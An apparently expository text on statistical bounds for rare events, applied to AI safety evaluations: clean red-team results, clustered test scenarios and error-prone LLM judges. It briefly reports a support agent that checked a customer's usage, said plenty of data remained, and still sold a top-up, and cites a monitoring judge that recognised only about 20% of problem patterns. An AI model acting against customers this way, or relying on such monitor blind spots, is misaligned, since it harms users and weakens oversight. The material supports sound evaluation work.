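Tuyl and colleagues point out that the 3 in the rule is a 95% upper limit on the expected number of events in a second test of the same size. A common mistake is to use it as a limit on the actual number, which also varies by chance around its mean. Under the uniform prior and for large n, the same calculation gives a probability of $1/2^{k+1}$ for exactly k events in the second test, so the probability is 93.75% for 3 or fewer events and 96.9% for 4 or fewer. Tuyl and colleagues therefore suggest a "Rule of Four" for counts.

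### Clean results in AI evaluations

Laboratories often cite red-teamers' failure to provoke harmful responses from a model as evidence that it is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the zero-event arithmetic to such claims. If AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, produces no harmful responses, the one-sided upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the paper's eight test suites has 2,100 items, and a run with no harmful responses would give a bound of 0.14%. These bounds assume independent prompts, an assumption that fails for sets built from a few templates.

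Kaur also considers how much a clean result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, a given harm rate and half that rate. The likelihood ratio measures this shift. It is the probability of a clean result under the lower rate divided by its probability under the higher rate. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by nearly 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. With 40 trials, the factor is 8.7 for rates of 10% and 5% but only 1.2 for 1% and 0.5%, so 40 clean trials are good evidence against frequent misbehavior but almost no evidence about rare misbehavior.

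When testing whether a model has a given harm rate or half that rate, a single harmful response can be weaker evidence than a clean run. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate, one harmful response is stronger evidence, and above it, a clean run is. If the higher rate is 1%, one harmful response even favors the lower rate, since a model with a 1% rate would produce about five.

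The required number of trials also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model's harm rate is at an unsafe level or at half that level. Kaur calculates that the regulator would need 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. With at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that laboratories should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and look for other kinds of evidence. Fewer trials would be needed if the unsafe rate were compared with a much lower rate instead of its half.

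Better elicitation can also reduce the number of trials needed. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by 9. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would provide if dangerous models misbehaved at a rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones at 0.05%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the factor drops to 1.5. Laboratories can measure the success rate against dangerous models by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur reports that almost none publish this rate, and readers can't weigh a clean result without it.

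In some tests, a single event means failure. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a method for detecting faults in the parts of a simulated decision-making system. On fault-free data, it reported no faults in 20 components. The one-sided exact bound on the false-report rate is 13.9%, below their preset limit of 20%, so they declared the method safe on this point. One false report would have raised the bound to 21.6%, and the method would have failed. A method with a true error rate of 5% would therefore have passed only 36% of the time.

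Zhu and Chang also report no errors in 54 finer units, which would give a bound of 5.4%. They still base their safety claim on the 20 components, because the 54 units lie inside those components and are not independent. They limit the claim to components like those tested, under the conditions tested, and do not conclude that the method never makes false reports.

Other zero-event results come from tasks that an agent can complete only in stages. Testers divide the task into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state before each one. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra this way on a four-milestone task, and both models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone.

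The obvious calculation multiplies the upper limits for the four milestones. With ten clean runs the one-sided 97.5% bound is 30.8%, and the product is 0.9%. Quigley and colleagues warn that this compounds the pessimism, since it assumes that chance made the agent look safer than it is at every milestone at once. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, avoid this by treating the 40 failures as a single result. They keep every combination of four success rates under which 40 failures have a probability of at least 2.5%. The largest product is about 1 in 16,600, which occurs when all four rates equal 8.8%, the two-sided limit for 0 in 40.

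That figure applies to a single pass through the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also used the clean record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts by a formula and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10. Both results assume that the agent's chance of success at a milestone is never higher in deployment than in the prepared test, whatever has happened before. The 40 runs do not test that assumption, and an agent that learns from its failures would violate it.

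## Choosing an interval: coverage, width and number of trials

Once a test has produced a few events, all the methods described so far except the Wald interval give reasonably similar limits. They still differ in how often the interval misses the true rate, in which direction it misses, and how wide an interval the tester has to accept in return for fewer misses. These differences matter less as events accumulate, so the number of trials often matters more than the method.

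### The limits for 1, 2, 3 and 5 events

The table gives two-sided 95% limits in percent. It shows the negative Wald and Agresti-Coull limits as calculated, though an analyst would report them as 0.

| Events / trials | Wald | Agresti-Coull | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 20 | −4.6 to 14.6 | −0.9 to 25.4 | 0.9 to 23.6 | 0.5 to 21.1 | 0.1 to 24.9 |
| 2 / 20 | −3.1 to 23.1 | 1.6 to 31.3 | 2.8 to 30.1 | 2.1 to 28.4 | 1.2 to 31.7 |
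| 3 / 20 | −0.6 to 30.6 | 4.4 to 36.9 | 5.2 to 36.0 | 4.4 to 34.9 | 3.2 to 37.9 |
| 5 / 20 | 6.0 to 44.0 | 10.8 to 47.2 | 11.2 to 46.9 | 10.2 to 46.4 | 8.7 to 49.1 |
| 1 / 40 | −2.3 to 7.3 | −0.7 to 14.0 | 0.4 to 12.9 | 0.3 to 11.1 | 0.06 to 13.2 |
| 2 / 40 | −1.8 to 11.8 | 0.5 to 17.4 | 1.4 to 16.5 | 1.1 to 15.1 | 0.6 to 16.9 |
| 3 / 40 | −0.7 to 15.7 | 1.9 to 20.6 | 2.6 to 19.9 | 2.2 to 18.7 | 1.6 to 20.4 |
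| 5 / 40 | 2.3 to 22.7 | 5.0 to 26.6 | 5.5 to 26.1 | 4.9 to 25.2 | 4.2 to 26.8 |
| 1 / 100 | −1.0 to 3.0 | −0.4 to 6.0 | 0.2 to 5.4 | 0.1 to 4.6 | 0.03 to 5.4 |
| 2 / 100 | −0.7 to 4.7 | 0.1 to 7.4 | 0.6 to 7.0 | 0.4 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 7.0 |
| 3 / 100 | −0.3 to 6.3 | 0.7 to 8.8 | 1.0 to 8.5 | 0.9 to 7.8 | 0.6 to 8.5 |
| 5 / 100 | 0.7 to 9.3 | 1.9 to 11.5 | 2.2 to 11.2 | 1.9 to 10.6 | 1.6 to 11.3 |

The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson upper limits are 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points apart with 20 trials, less than a point apart with 40, and almost the same with 100. Their lower limits stay further apart in relative terms. For 1 event in 100 trials, Wilson's lower limit is about seven times Clopper-Pearson's. In every row, Wilson has the highest lower limit of the five intervals, and Jeffreys has the lowest upper limit apart from Wald.

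### Exact coverage with 40 trials

The next table adds up the binomial probabilities of all counts whose intervals contain the true rate, as in the earlier sections.

| Method | True rate 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 18.2% | 55.3% | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| Agresti-Coull | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 95.8% |
| Wilson | 98.3% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| Jeffreys | 98.3% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
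| Clopper-Pearson | 98.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |

McGrath and Burke calculated the same coverage at 10% for the four methods they studied, which did not include Jeffreys.

The Jeffreys and Clopper-Pearson intervals have different limits but identical coverage at three of the four rates, because they contain the true rate for the same event counts. At a rate of 5%, both contain it when there are 0 to 5 events.

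Coverage at four rates can't show a method's worst case, such as the drops described earlier to 83.7% for Wilson and 88.6% for Jeffreys. For large tests, Brown and colleagues calculated Wilson's minimum coverage with the deep dips nearest zero left out. It is 92% among true rates with at least 1 expected event and 93.6% among those with at least 5.

### Is approximate better than exact?

Agresti and Coull argued in 1998 that approximate intervals are better than exact ones, because the Clopper-Pearson method's coverage exceeds 95% at nearly every true rate, which makes its intervals wider. Brown and colleagues agreed. They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for tests of up to 40 trials. For larger tests they consider these two and Agresti-Coull about equally good, and they recommend Agresti-Coull because it is the easiest to present. Ease of presentation matters little to a tester with a computer,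 and Agresti-Coull can give a higher upper limit. For 1 event in 100 trials, the first table shows an upper limit of 6.0% for Agresti-Coull and 5.4% for both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson.

Several statisticians who commented on the paper wanted coverage that never falls below 95%. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected that Brown and colleagues treated too much coverage as just as bad as too little. They preferred an interval that covers the true rate more often than promised to one that covers it less often. George Casella added that computers can now find the shortest interval with guaranteed coverage, so there is no need to rely on a formula.

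In a safety test, an upper limit below the true rate is the more serious error. The worst case for each count is a true rate just above that count's upper limit, because every test with that many events or fewer then gives an upper limit that is too low. For 40 trials, the table gives the probability of this error in each worst case. A two-sided 95% interval is supposed to keep it at 2.5%.

| Method | Just above the limit for 0 events | 1 event | 2 events | 3 events |
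|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | nearly 100% | 19.8% | 13.6% | 10.8% |
| Jeffreys | 8.2% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Wilson | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Agresti-Coull | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Safety is therefore a strong reason to avoid the Wald interval and a fairly strong reason to avoid the Jeffreys interval. The Jeffreys upper limits are too low about twice as often as intended, and over three times as often for a count of zero. The modified Jeffreys interval fixes this only for a count of zero. Safety is a weak reason to avoid the two-sided Wilson interval, because its poor coverage near zero comes almost entirely from lower limits that are too high.

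One-sided Wilson bounds are less reliable. For 0 events in 40 trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 6.3%, but a model with a rate just above that would show no events in 40 trials 7.3% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow. Clopper-Pearson is a better choice for a tester who reports only an upper bound.

The main argument against the Clopper-Pearson interval is its width. For 3 events in 40 trials, it is 18.8 points wide, 9% wider than the Wilson interval at 17.3. But two thirds of the extra width is at the lower end, and the upper limit is only half a point higher. Corcoran and Mehta also calculated the expected length, with 25 trials, of two less conservative intervals that still guarantee 95% coverage. At true rates below 10%, both were shorter than the Wilson interval. Brown and colleagues replied that, on the same graph, the guaranteed intervals could be 8%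 longer than Jeffreys and 10% longer than Wilson, which they did not consider negligible. Those differences occur at more moderate rates, so they have little bearing on rare misbehavior.

Thomas Santner, another commentator, suggested a compromise. He calculated guaranteed intervals for 50 trials at a level of 93.5%, chosen so that the average coverage was near 95%. Brown and colleagues thought the method needlessly complicated. It also gives up the 95% guarantee, which was the reason for using such intervals.

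Their best argument is that most statistical models hold only approximately, so the coverage calculated from them is approximate too, and insisting on guaranteed coverage promises more precision than the model can deliver. They admit that the binomial model sometimes holds very closely. It does for repeated responses to a single fixed prompt, so the guarantee that Nazeri and colleagues sought from Clopper-Pearson limits is meaningful there. When 40 trials share a handful of scenarios, no binomial interval has guaranteed coverage, and adding half a point to the upper limit does not restore the guarantee.

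Clopper-Pearson is the best default for claiming that a model's misbehavior rate is at or below a given value. It guarantees at least the stated coverage, and its upper limit is about half a percentage point higher than Wilson's at 3 misbehaviors in 40 trials and almost the same at 100 trials. The Wilson interval is just as good for describing the result in general, but not for arguing that a model misbehaves at least at a given rate.

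### What recent simulations add

Two recent papers on evaluating language models tested these methods by simulation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* repeated the experiment described earlier five times with different random seeds. The standard errors of the coverage estimates were about 0.1 percentage points or less, so the 95% Wald interval's 92.5% coverage at 100 trials is not due to chance.

They also measured width. The Wald interval multiplies the standard error by 1.96, while a normal interval designed for 92.5% coverage would multiply it by 1.78. The Wald interval is therefore wider than it needs to be for the coverage it achieves, and so is the bootstrap interval. They recommend the Wilson interval or a credible interval with a uniform prior, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide.

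The design favors the uniform prior because the researchers drew the true rates from that same distribution, which guaranteed that the credible interval had correct coverage on average. Few of those rates were near zero.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) tested rates closer to those of rare events. It covers programs that sort texts into categories and measures of their performance such as recall, the share of relevant texts that a program finds. The simulation drew samples of 10 to 250 independent texts, with true success rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. Coverage is the same whether one counts successes or failures, so a 95% success rate corresponds to a 5% misbehavior rate.

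At that rate, the Wald and ordinary bootstrap intervals each had 66% coverage with 20 texts. With 10 texts, coverage was 40.1% for Wald and 38.1% for the bootstrap. Exact calculation gives 64% and 40% for the Wald interval, close to the simulated values. The lowest Wilson coverage was 89%, with 11 texts at the same rate. With 11 texts, the Wilson interval for 2 failures starts at 5.1%, just above the true rate, so the interval misses the true rate whenever a sample has 2 or more failures. Agresti-Coull coverage never fell below 92.5%, and Clopper-Pearson coverage was almost always above 95%.

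The Wilson interval's coverage is lowest at a true rate of about 0.18/n, which is 1.8% for a sample of 10 texts and 0.07% for 250. These results don't show that low point because the simulation included no true rates below 5%.

Anglin recommends Agresti-Coull as the default and describes the extra width of Clopper-Pearson as a modest drawback, which contradicts the advice in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Both papers looked at the same kind of widths, so they disagree only about how much extra width is acceptable. For upper limits on rare misbehavior, the first table supports Anglin's view.

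Anglin also proposed a repaired bootstrap, which adds one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. For 3 events in 40 trials, it gives an interval of about 2.4% to 19.0%. For no events in 40 trials, it gives 0% to 7.1%, while the ordinary bootstrap gives 0% to 0%. Its coverage was at or near 95% in every condition tested, but adding two of each sometimes reduced coverage to 25% in small samples with high success rates. This method isn't needed for a simple misbehavior rate, because the formulas work at least as well, but it is useful for scores such as F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are relevant) and has no simple interval formula.

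### Precision relative to a rare rate

A margin of error (half the interval's width) of 4 percentage points is narrow for a rate of 50% but too wide to be useful for a rate of 1%. McGrath and Burke therefore divide the margin by the rate to get a relative margin. They aim for a relative margin of at most 0.5, consider values up to 0.75 acceptable, and treat 1 as the upper limit.

Dividing the standard error of the observed share by p gives

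$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For a rare event, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative standard error is about 1/√(np) and depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of events. It is about 58% with 3 expected events and about 18% with 30.

With 3 events in 20, 40 or 100 trials, the lower Wilson limit is about a third of the observed share and the upper limit is 2.4 to 2.8 times the observed share. The upper limit is much lower for 3 events in 100 trials than for 3 in 40, but the uncertainty relative to the rate is about as large.

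| Result | Observed share | Wilson interval | Limits as multiples of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 40 | 7.5% | 2.6% to 19.9% | 0.34 and 2.65 |
| 30 in 400 | 7.5% | 5.3% to 10.5% | 0.71 and 1.40 |
| 30 in 4,000 | 0.75% | 0.53% to 1.07% | 0.70 and 1.42 |

If the observed rate stays the same, ten times as many trials make the interval a little over three times narrower. Going from 400 to 4,000 trials without observing more events leaves the relative precision unchanged. With 30 events, the choice of method hardly matters. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 30 events in 400 trials is 5.1% to 10.5%.

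McGrath and Burke reach the same conclusion. They compare four intervals on whether the relative margin of error is below 0.5 and coverage is between 94% and 96%. At a true rate of 10%, at least one interval first meets both criteria at 140 trials, and all four do at 160. At a true rate of 1%, this takes 1,600 and 1,800 trials. These trial counts correspond to 14 to 18 expected events, so by this standard the Wald interval is bad mainly where every interval is too wide to be useful.

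This standard suits a tester who wants to estimate a rate, but it is too strict for one who wants to rule out high rates. The Wilson interval for 3 in 40 has a relative margin of 1.15, which is too large under the standard, yet it rules out a rate of 25%, and that may be all the decision requires. At a true rate of 1%, getting coverage within three points of 95% and a relative margin of at most 1, and keeping both at all larger sample sizes, takes 440 trials for Wilson, 710 for Clopper-Pearson and 1,500 for Wald. The Clopper-Pearson figure is partly due to the standard rejecting coverage above 98%, though such coverage is not a defect in a safety claim.

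The expected widths of the two intervals give a fairer estimate of how many extra trials Clopper-Pearson needs for its coverage guarantee. At a true rate of 10%, the relative margin falls to 0.40 at 220 trials for Wilson and at 240 for Clopper-Pearson, about 9% more. A planning formula in the same paper gives about 300 Clopper-Pearson trials for this margin, more than the paper's table of widths requires.

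### Choosing the number of trials

A tester who wants to estimate a rate can solve the relative-margin formula for n. With a guessed rate p* and a relative margin r, it gives

$$n=\frac{z^2(1-p^*)}{r^2\,p^*}$$

| Relative margin | Expected events | Trials if the rate is 5% | Trials if the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 | 73 | 381 |
| 0.75 | about 7 | 130 | 677 |
| 0.5 | about 15 | 292 | 1,522 |
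| 0.25 | about 60 | 1,168 | 6,085 |

The formula comes from the Wald interval, but it is safe for planning because it fixes the expected number of events, so it never gives a very small number of trials for a rare behavior. The tester can still report a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval afterwards. Anglin gets a similar number from Agresti-Coull widths. A margin of 2.5 percentage points around a 95% success rate, or a relative margin of 0.5 for the 5% failure rate, requires 314 observations.

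The weak point of this calculation is that the tester has to guess the rate. If the tester plans 292 trials for a rate of 5% and the true rate is 1%, the expected number of events is 2.9, the relative margin is above 1, and there is a 5% chance of seeing no events. McGrath and Burke suggest using earlier results or expert knowledge, and note that knowing the order of magnitude may be enough. A tester who can't decide between two guesses should plan for the lower one if the budget allows, since a higher true rate would only improve the relative precision.

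Many safety tests are instead meant to show that the rate is below some threshold. The tester chooses the largest number of events that will still count as a pass, then finds the smallest n for which the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound with that many events is below the threshold. The table lists these values of n for a threshold of 10%. In every row, a model whose true rate is 10% passes at most 5% of the time.

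| Events allowed | Trials | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 55.7% | 22.6% |
| 1 | 46 | 76.5% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 61 | 87.7% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 76 | 93.4% | 46.9% |
| 4 | 89 | 96.7% | 53.9% |

The plan that allows no events needs the fewest trials, but a model with a true rate of 2% fails it almost half the time. With 61 trials and up to two events allowed, the same model passes 88% of the time. A model at 5%, half the threshold, needs roughly 180 trials to have an 80% chance of passing. As with the choice between 299 and 473 trials, the tester has to pick one row before the first trial.

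## When trials are clustered, miscounted or selected

The intervals so far assume that a count of 3 in 40 comes from 40 independent trials, that each trial was scored correctly, that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance, and that nobody selected the test because of its result. Real AI tests often break at least one of these assumptions. Depending on which one fails, the upper limit for the same count can fall to 17% or rise above 50%.

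### Ten runs each of four scenarios

Suppose the 40 trials are four scenarios with ten runs each. Some scenarios elicit misbehavior more often than others, so runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. The within-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this tendency as the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between scenarios. At ρ = 0 the runs are independent, and at ρ = 1 all ten runs of a scenario end the same way. With a true rate of 7.5% and ρ = 0.3, if one run of a scenario produces an event, any other run of that scenario has a 35% chance of producing one too.

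Each score has variance p(1 − p), and two scores from the same scenario have covariance ρp(1 − p). The sum of m scores from one scenario has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is m·p(1 − p) times

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

The factor by which clustering inflates the variance is called the design effect, a term from survey statistics. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give as much information. With 40 trials, ten runs per scenario and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the effective sample size is 40/3.7, or 10.8. For an observed share of 7.5%, the Wilson interval is then 1.1% to 36.1%, compared with 2.6% to 19.9% for 40 independent trials.

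The result depends heavily on ρ, which varies a lot between tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it for two benchmarks. In GSM-Symbolic, where each school mathematics problem is one of many variants of a template, the correlation between variants was 0.74 for a small mathematics model. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was typically 0.037. Both figures measure correlation in correct answers, not in misbehavior.

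| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Wilson interval for 3 in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 | 2.6% to 19.9% |
| 0.037 | 1.3 | 30.0 | 2.2% to 22.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 21.1 | 1.8% to 26.3% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 1.1% to 36.1% |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 0.6% to 50.4% |

Running the same four scenarios more often adds little precision, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 4/ρ, which is 13.3 at ρ = 0.3. Qiu calculates that with 20 GSM-Symbolic templates, going from 5 to 10 problems per template lowers the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%. Adding scenarios is the way to gain precision. Forty scenarios with one run each have a design effect of 1, whatever the correlation. In Anglin's example of 400 texts, with a correlation of 0.1 and a success rate of 90%, the margin of error is 4.3 points if each person wrote 10 of the texts and 9.3 points if each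 wrote 50.

### How often the ordinary interval misses

Clustering sharply lowers the coverage of an ordinary confidence interval without making the interval look unusual. If one scenario type in five makes a model misbehave in half of its runs and the other types never do, the true rate is 10%. The Wilson interval contains 10% in 94.3% of tests when the tester draws a new scenario for each of 40 runs, but in only 41% when the tester draws four scenarios and runs each ten times. In another 41% of the four-scenario tests, none of the scenarios is of the dangerous type, so the model never misbehaves and the interval's upper limit is 8.8%.

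Qiu found the same pattern in real results. The ordinary 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool in 99% of draws when 100 GSM-Symbolic problems came from 100 templates, but in 51% when they came from 10. The average width stayed between 13 and 14 points, so nobody could have noticed the problem from the intervals.

In Anglin's simulation, between 5 and 50 people each wrote about 30 texts, and a classifier was right about 90% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.11 within each person. The unadjusted Agresti-Coull interval, which did well on independent texts, contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. With about three texts per person, the design effect is about 1.2, and coverage fell much less.

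### Correcting for clusters when there are only four

A tester can estimate ρ from the test itself, but four scenarios and three events provide very little information about it. The usual analysis-of-variance estimate is 0.22 if all three events occurred in one scenario, 0.03 if they split two and one, and −0.07 if they occurred in three different scenarios. Even if the runs were independent, all three events would occur in the same scenario 4.9% of the time.

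The clustered standard error is a common correction that avoids estimating ρ explicitly. For every pair of scores in the same scenario, it multiplies their deviations from the mean and adds the product to the ordinary variance. If all three events came from one scenario, the standard error rises from 4.2 to 6.5 points, and the interval runs from −5.2% to 20.2%. If they came from three different scenarios, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the interval runs from 3.3% to 11.7%, which is narrower than the uncorrected Wald interval. With no events, the standard error is still zero.

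*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tested the clustered version of the normal interval on simulated clusters of questions. Each simulation drew an overall success rate and a concentration parameter, then gave each cluster its own success rate around the overall one. When data were scarce, neither the plain normal interval nor the clustered version had nominal coverage. Only a Bayesian analysis that modeled the clusters had it at every sample size.

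That success is partly due to the simulation drawing its parameters from the same priors that the analysis used. The prior for d also assumes strong clustering, with a 90% probability that the correlation, which is 1/(1 + d) in this model, exceeds 0.3. A tester who adopts the method for safety scenarios should check that assumption, since four scenarios provide too little data to correct it.

Similarly, bootstrapping whole scenarios fails because the resamples contain only the scenarios in the test. Qiu found that this method's coverage was 85% with 10 templates, 53% when 40 programming tasks came from two software projects, and 0% when they all came from one.

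Two other corrections did better. Anglin's reduces the effective sample size further, multiplying it by (z/t)² to allow for the small number of clusters. Here z is 1.96 and t is the corresponding quantile of Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. With 20 people in the simulation, this raised the Agresti-Coull interval's coverage from 93.0% to 94.7%. With four scenarios, t is 3.18, so the effective sample size falls from 10.8 to 4.1 and the Wilson interval for 3 in 40 becomes 0.5% to 55.6%. This width is reasonable, because four scenarios give little information about all the others.

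Qiu instead takes ρ from earlier data and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On single-attempt scores, this brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%, even where the bootstrap failed. The earlier data must contain enough clusters (Qiu recommends at least 15) and should come from a similar model, because ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark. Across the systems tested on SWE-bench Verified, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073.

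The method did not work for estimating the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage fell to 76% with 10 templates. Testers who report whether a model ever misbehaves in many attempts use the same kind of score, so the method may fail for them too.

### A rule with no violations in 456 runs

Clustering matters just as much when no violations are observed. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examined 456 published runs, four on each of 114 tasks, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as a telephone company's support agent for simulated customers. One rule allowed the agent at most one tool call per message, and no run broke it.

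If the 456 runs were independent, the one-sided upper bound on the violation rate would be $1-0.05^{1/456}$, or 0.66%. Huang calls this figure optimistic and counts the 114 tasks as the independent units, which gives 2.6%. The larger bound doesn't require an estimate of ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task, which can't be estimated when there are no violations. It applies to the share of tasks that would produce at least one violation in four attempts, and the violation rate per run cannot exceed that share. If ρ were 0.3, the effective sample size would be 240 and the bound 1.2%.

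For 40 clean runs of four scenarios, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 52.7% instead of 7.2%.

### Which scenarios the interval describes

The right interval depends on which scenarios the tester wants to make a claim about. If the claim concerns only the four scenarios in the test, the differences between them add no error, because a repeat of the test would use the same four. The interval from 2.6% to 19.9% then describes the average rate over these scenarios and is, if anything, slightly too wide. If the claim concerns all the scenarios from which the tester drew the four, the draw adds uncertainty, and the interval from 1.1% to 36.1% is the better choice (or the wider one with Anglin's correction). Anglin makes the same distinction for text classifiers, which need the adjustment only if they will be used on texts by people outside the sample.

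For cases in between, Qiu's formula multiplies the variance between sources by 1 − t/T when the test uses t of the T sources that exist. Testing four of five possible scenarios leaves a fifth of that variance, and testing four of thousands leaves nearly all of it.

Neither interval necessarily describes how the model will behave in real use. A random sample from a list of scenarios supports claims about that list, but real users may bring situations that are not on it. Huang requires every statistical claim to name the distribution of runs it refers to, and points out that a published set of runs does not specify one. The 2.6% bound applies to tasks like the 114 tested, so Huang does not treat it as a limit on risk in deployment.

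Huang also shows how much the count depends on the definition of an event. Another rule required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling a top-up, and the scorer found no violations in the 181 runs where it applied. In one of those runs, the agent checked the usage twice, told the customer that plenty of data was left, and then sold the top-up anyway. The rule's wording allowed this, so it didn't count as a violation.

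### When the judge is wrong

Testers often leave the scoring to a judge, usually another language model that reads each run and flags misbehavior. A judge can make two kinds of mistakes. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a run with a real event, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a clean run. If the true rate is p, the expected share of flagged runs is

$$f = p\cdot \mathrm{Se}+(1-p)(1-\mathrm{Sp})$$

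Suppose that a model never misbehaves and the judge wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. In 40 runs, the judge will flag at least one 87% of the time and at least three 32% of the time. A tester who sees three flags and calculates a Wilson interval will wrongly conclude that the model misbehaves at least 2.6% of the time.

False alarms are the main danger when the behavior is rare, because nearly all runs are clean. With a true rate of 1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 5.85% of runs, almost six times the true rate. Lowering the sensitivity to 50% only changes this to 5.45%. In general, the relative error includes the false-alarm rate divided by the true rate, so the effect of false alarms grows as the behavior gets rarer, while the effect of missed events stays the same (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, 2026). In the simulations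 in *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on estimating how common a disease is from imperfect tests, specificity also limited the accuracy when the disease was rare.

If the tester knows both error rates, solving the equation for p removes the bias. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978:

$$\hat p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{f+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 3 of 40 runs, the estimated misbehavior rate is the flagged share (7.5%) minus the false positive rate (5%), divided by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This gives 0.025/0.85, or 2.9%. The same formula converts the limits of an interval for the flagged share. The Wilson limits of 2.6% and 19.9% become −2.8%, which the tester reports as 0%, and 17.5%. Because this interval includes 0%, the three flags are compatible with a model that never misbehaves.

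In practice the tester has to estimate the error rates from calibration runs, which people have labeled as well as the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add this uncertainty to the interval. With $c_0$ clean calibration runs and $c_1$ that contain an event, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{c_0}+p^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{c_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}$$

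Their interval also adds a few imaginary results to each count, as Agresti and Coull did. If the judge wrongly flagged 5 of 100 clean calibration runs and caught 18 of 20 real events, the interval for 3 flags in 40 runs is 0% to 19.3%. If the error rates were known exactly, the same method would give an upper limit of 18.3%.

In this example, uncertainty about false alarms contributes about 20 times as much variance as uncertainty about missed events, because the second term of the formula has a factor of (1 − p)² and the third a factor of p². Labeling clean runs is therefore more useful than labeling runs with misbehavior, but even 100 labeled clean runs leave the corrected misbehavior rate very uncertain. With 5 false alarms in 100, the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is 2.2% to 11.2%. At the lower end, the corrected misbehavior rate would be about 6%. At the upper end, false alarms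 alone would produce more than 3 flags on average.

With only three flags, it is usually simpler for a person to read the flagged runs. If one of the three is real, the result is 1 confirmed event in 40. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, similarly counts the violations that an automatic check can verify and corrects only the judge's verdicts on the remaining runs, because its judge flags too many. If such a check had verified one of the three events here and the judge had flagged two of the other 39 runs, the corrected estimate with the error rates above would be 2.6%. *ScopeBench* reports corrected values only as a sensitivity analysis beside the raw ones.

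### Missed events and borrowed error rates

Reading the flagged runs doesn't reveal the events that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling customer transactions and recognized only about 20% of the problem patterns. According to the paper, a 0% flag rate from such a judge cannot bound the true rate without independent human data.

This is correct if the sensitivity is unknown. If the tester knew that the judge caught exactly 20% of events and never raised a false alarm, 0 flags in 40 runs would still give a one-sided upper bound of 36%, five times the usual 7.2%. But the 20% refers to kinds of failure, and the correction needs the share of individual events the judge catches, which the paper did not measure. To estimate that share, a tester has to read a sample of the runs the judge passed or give the judge runs with known events.

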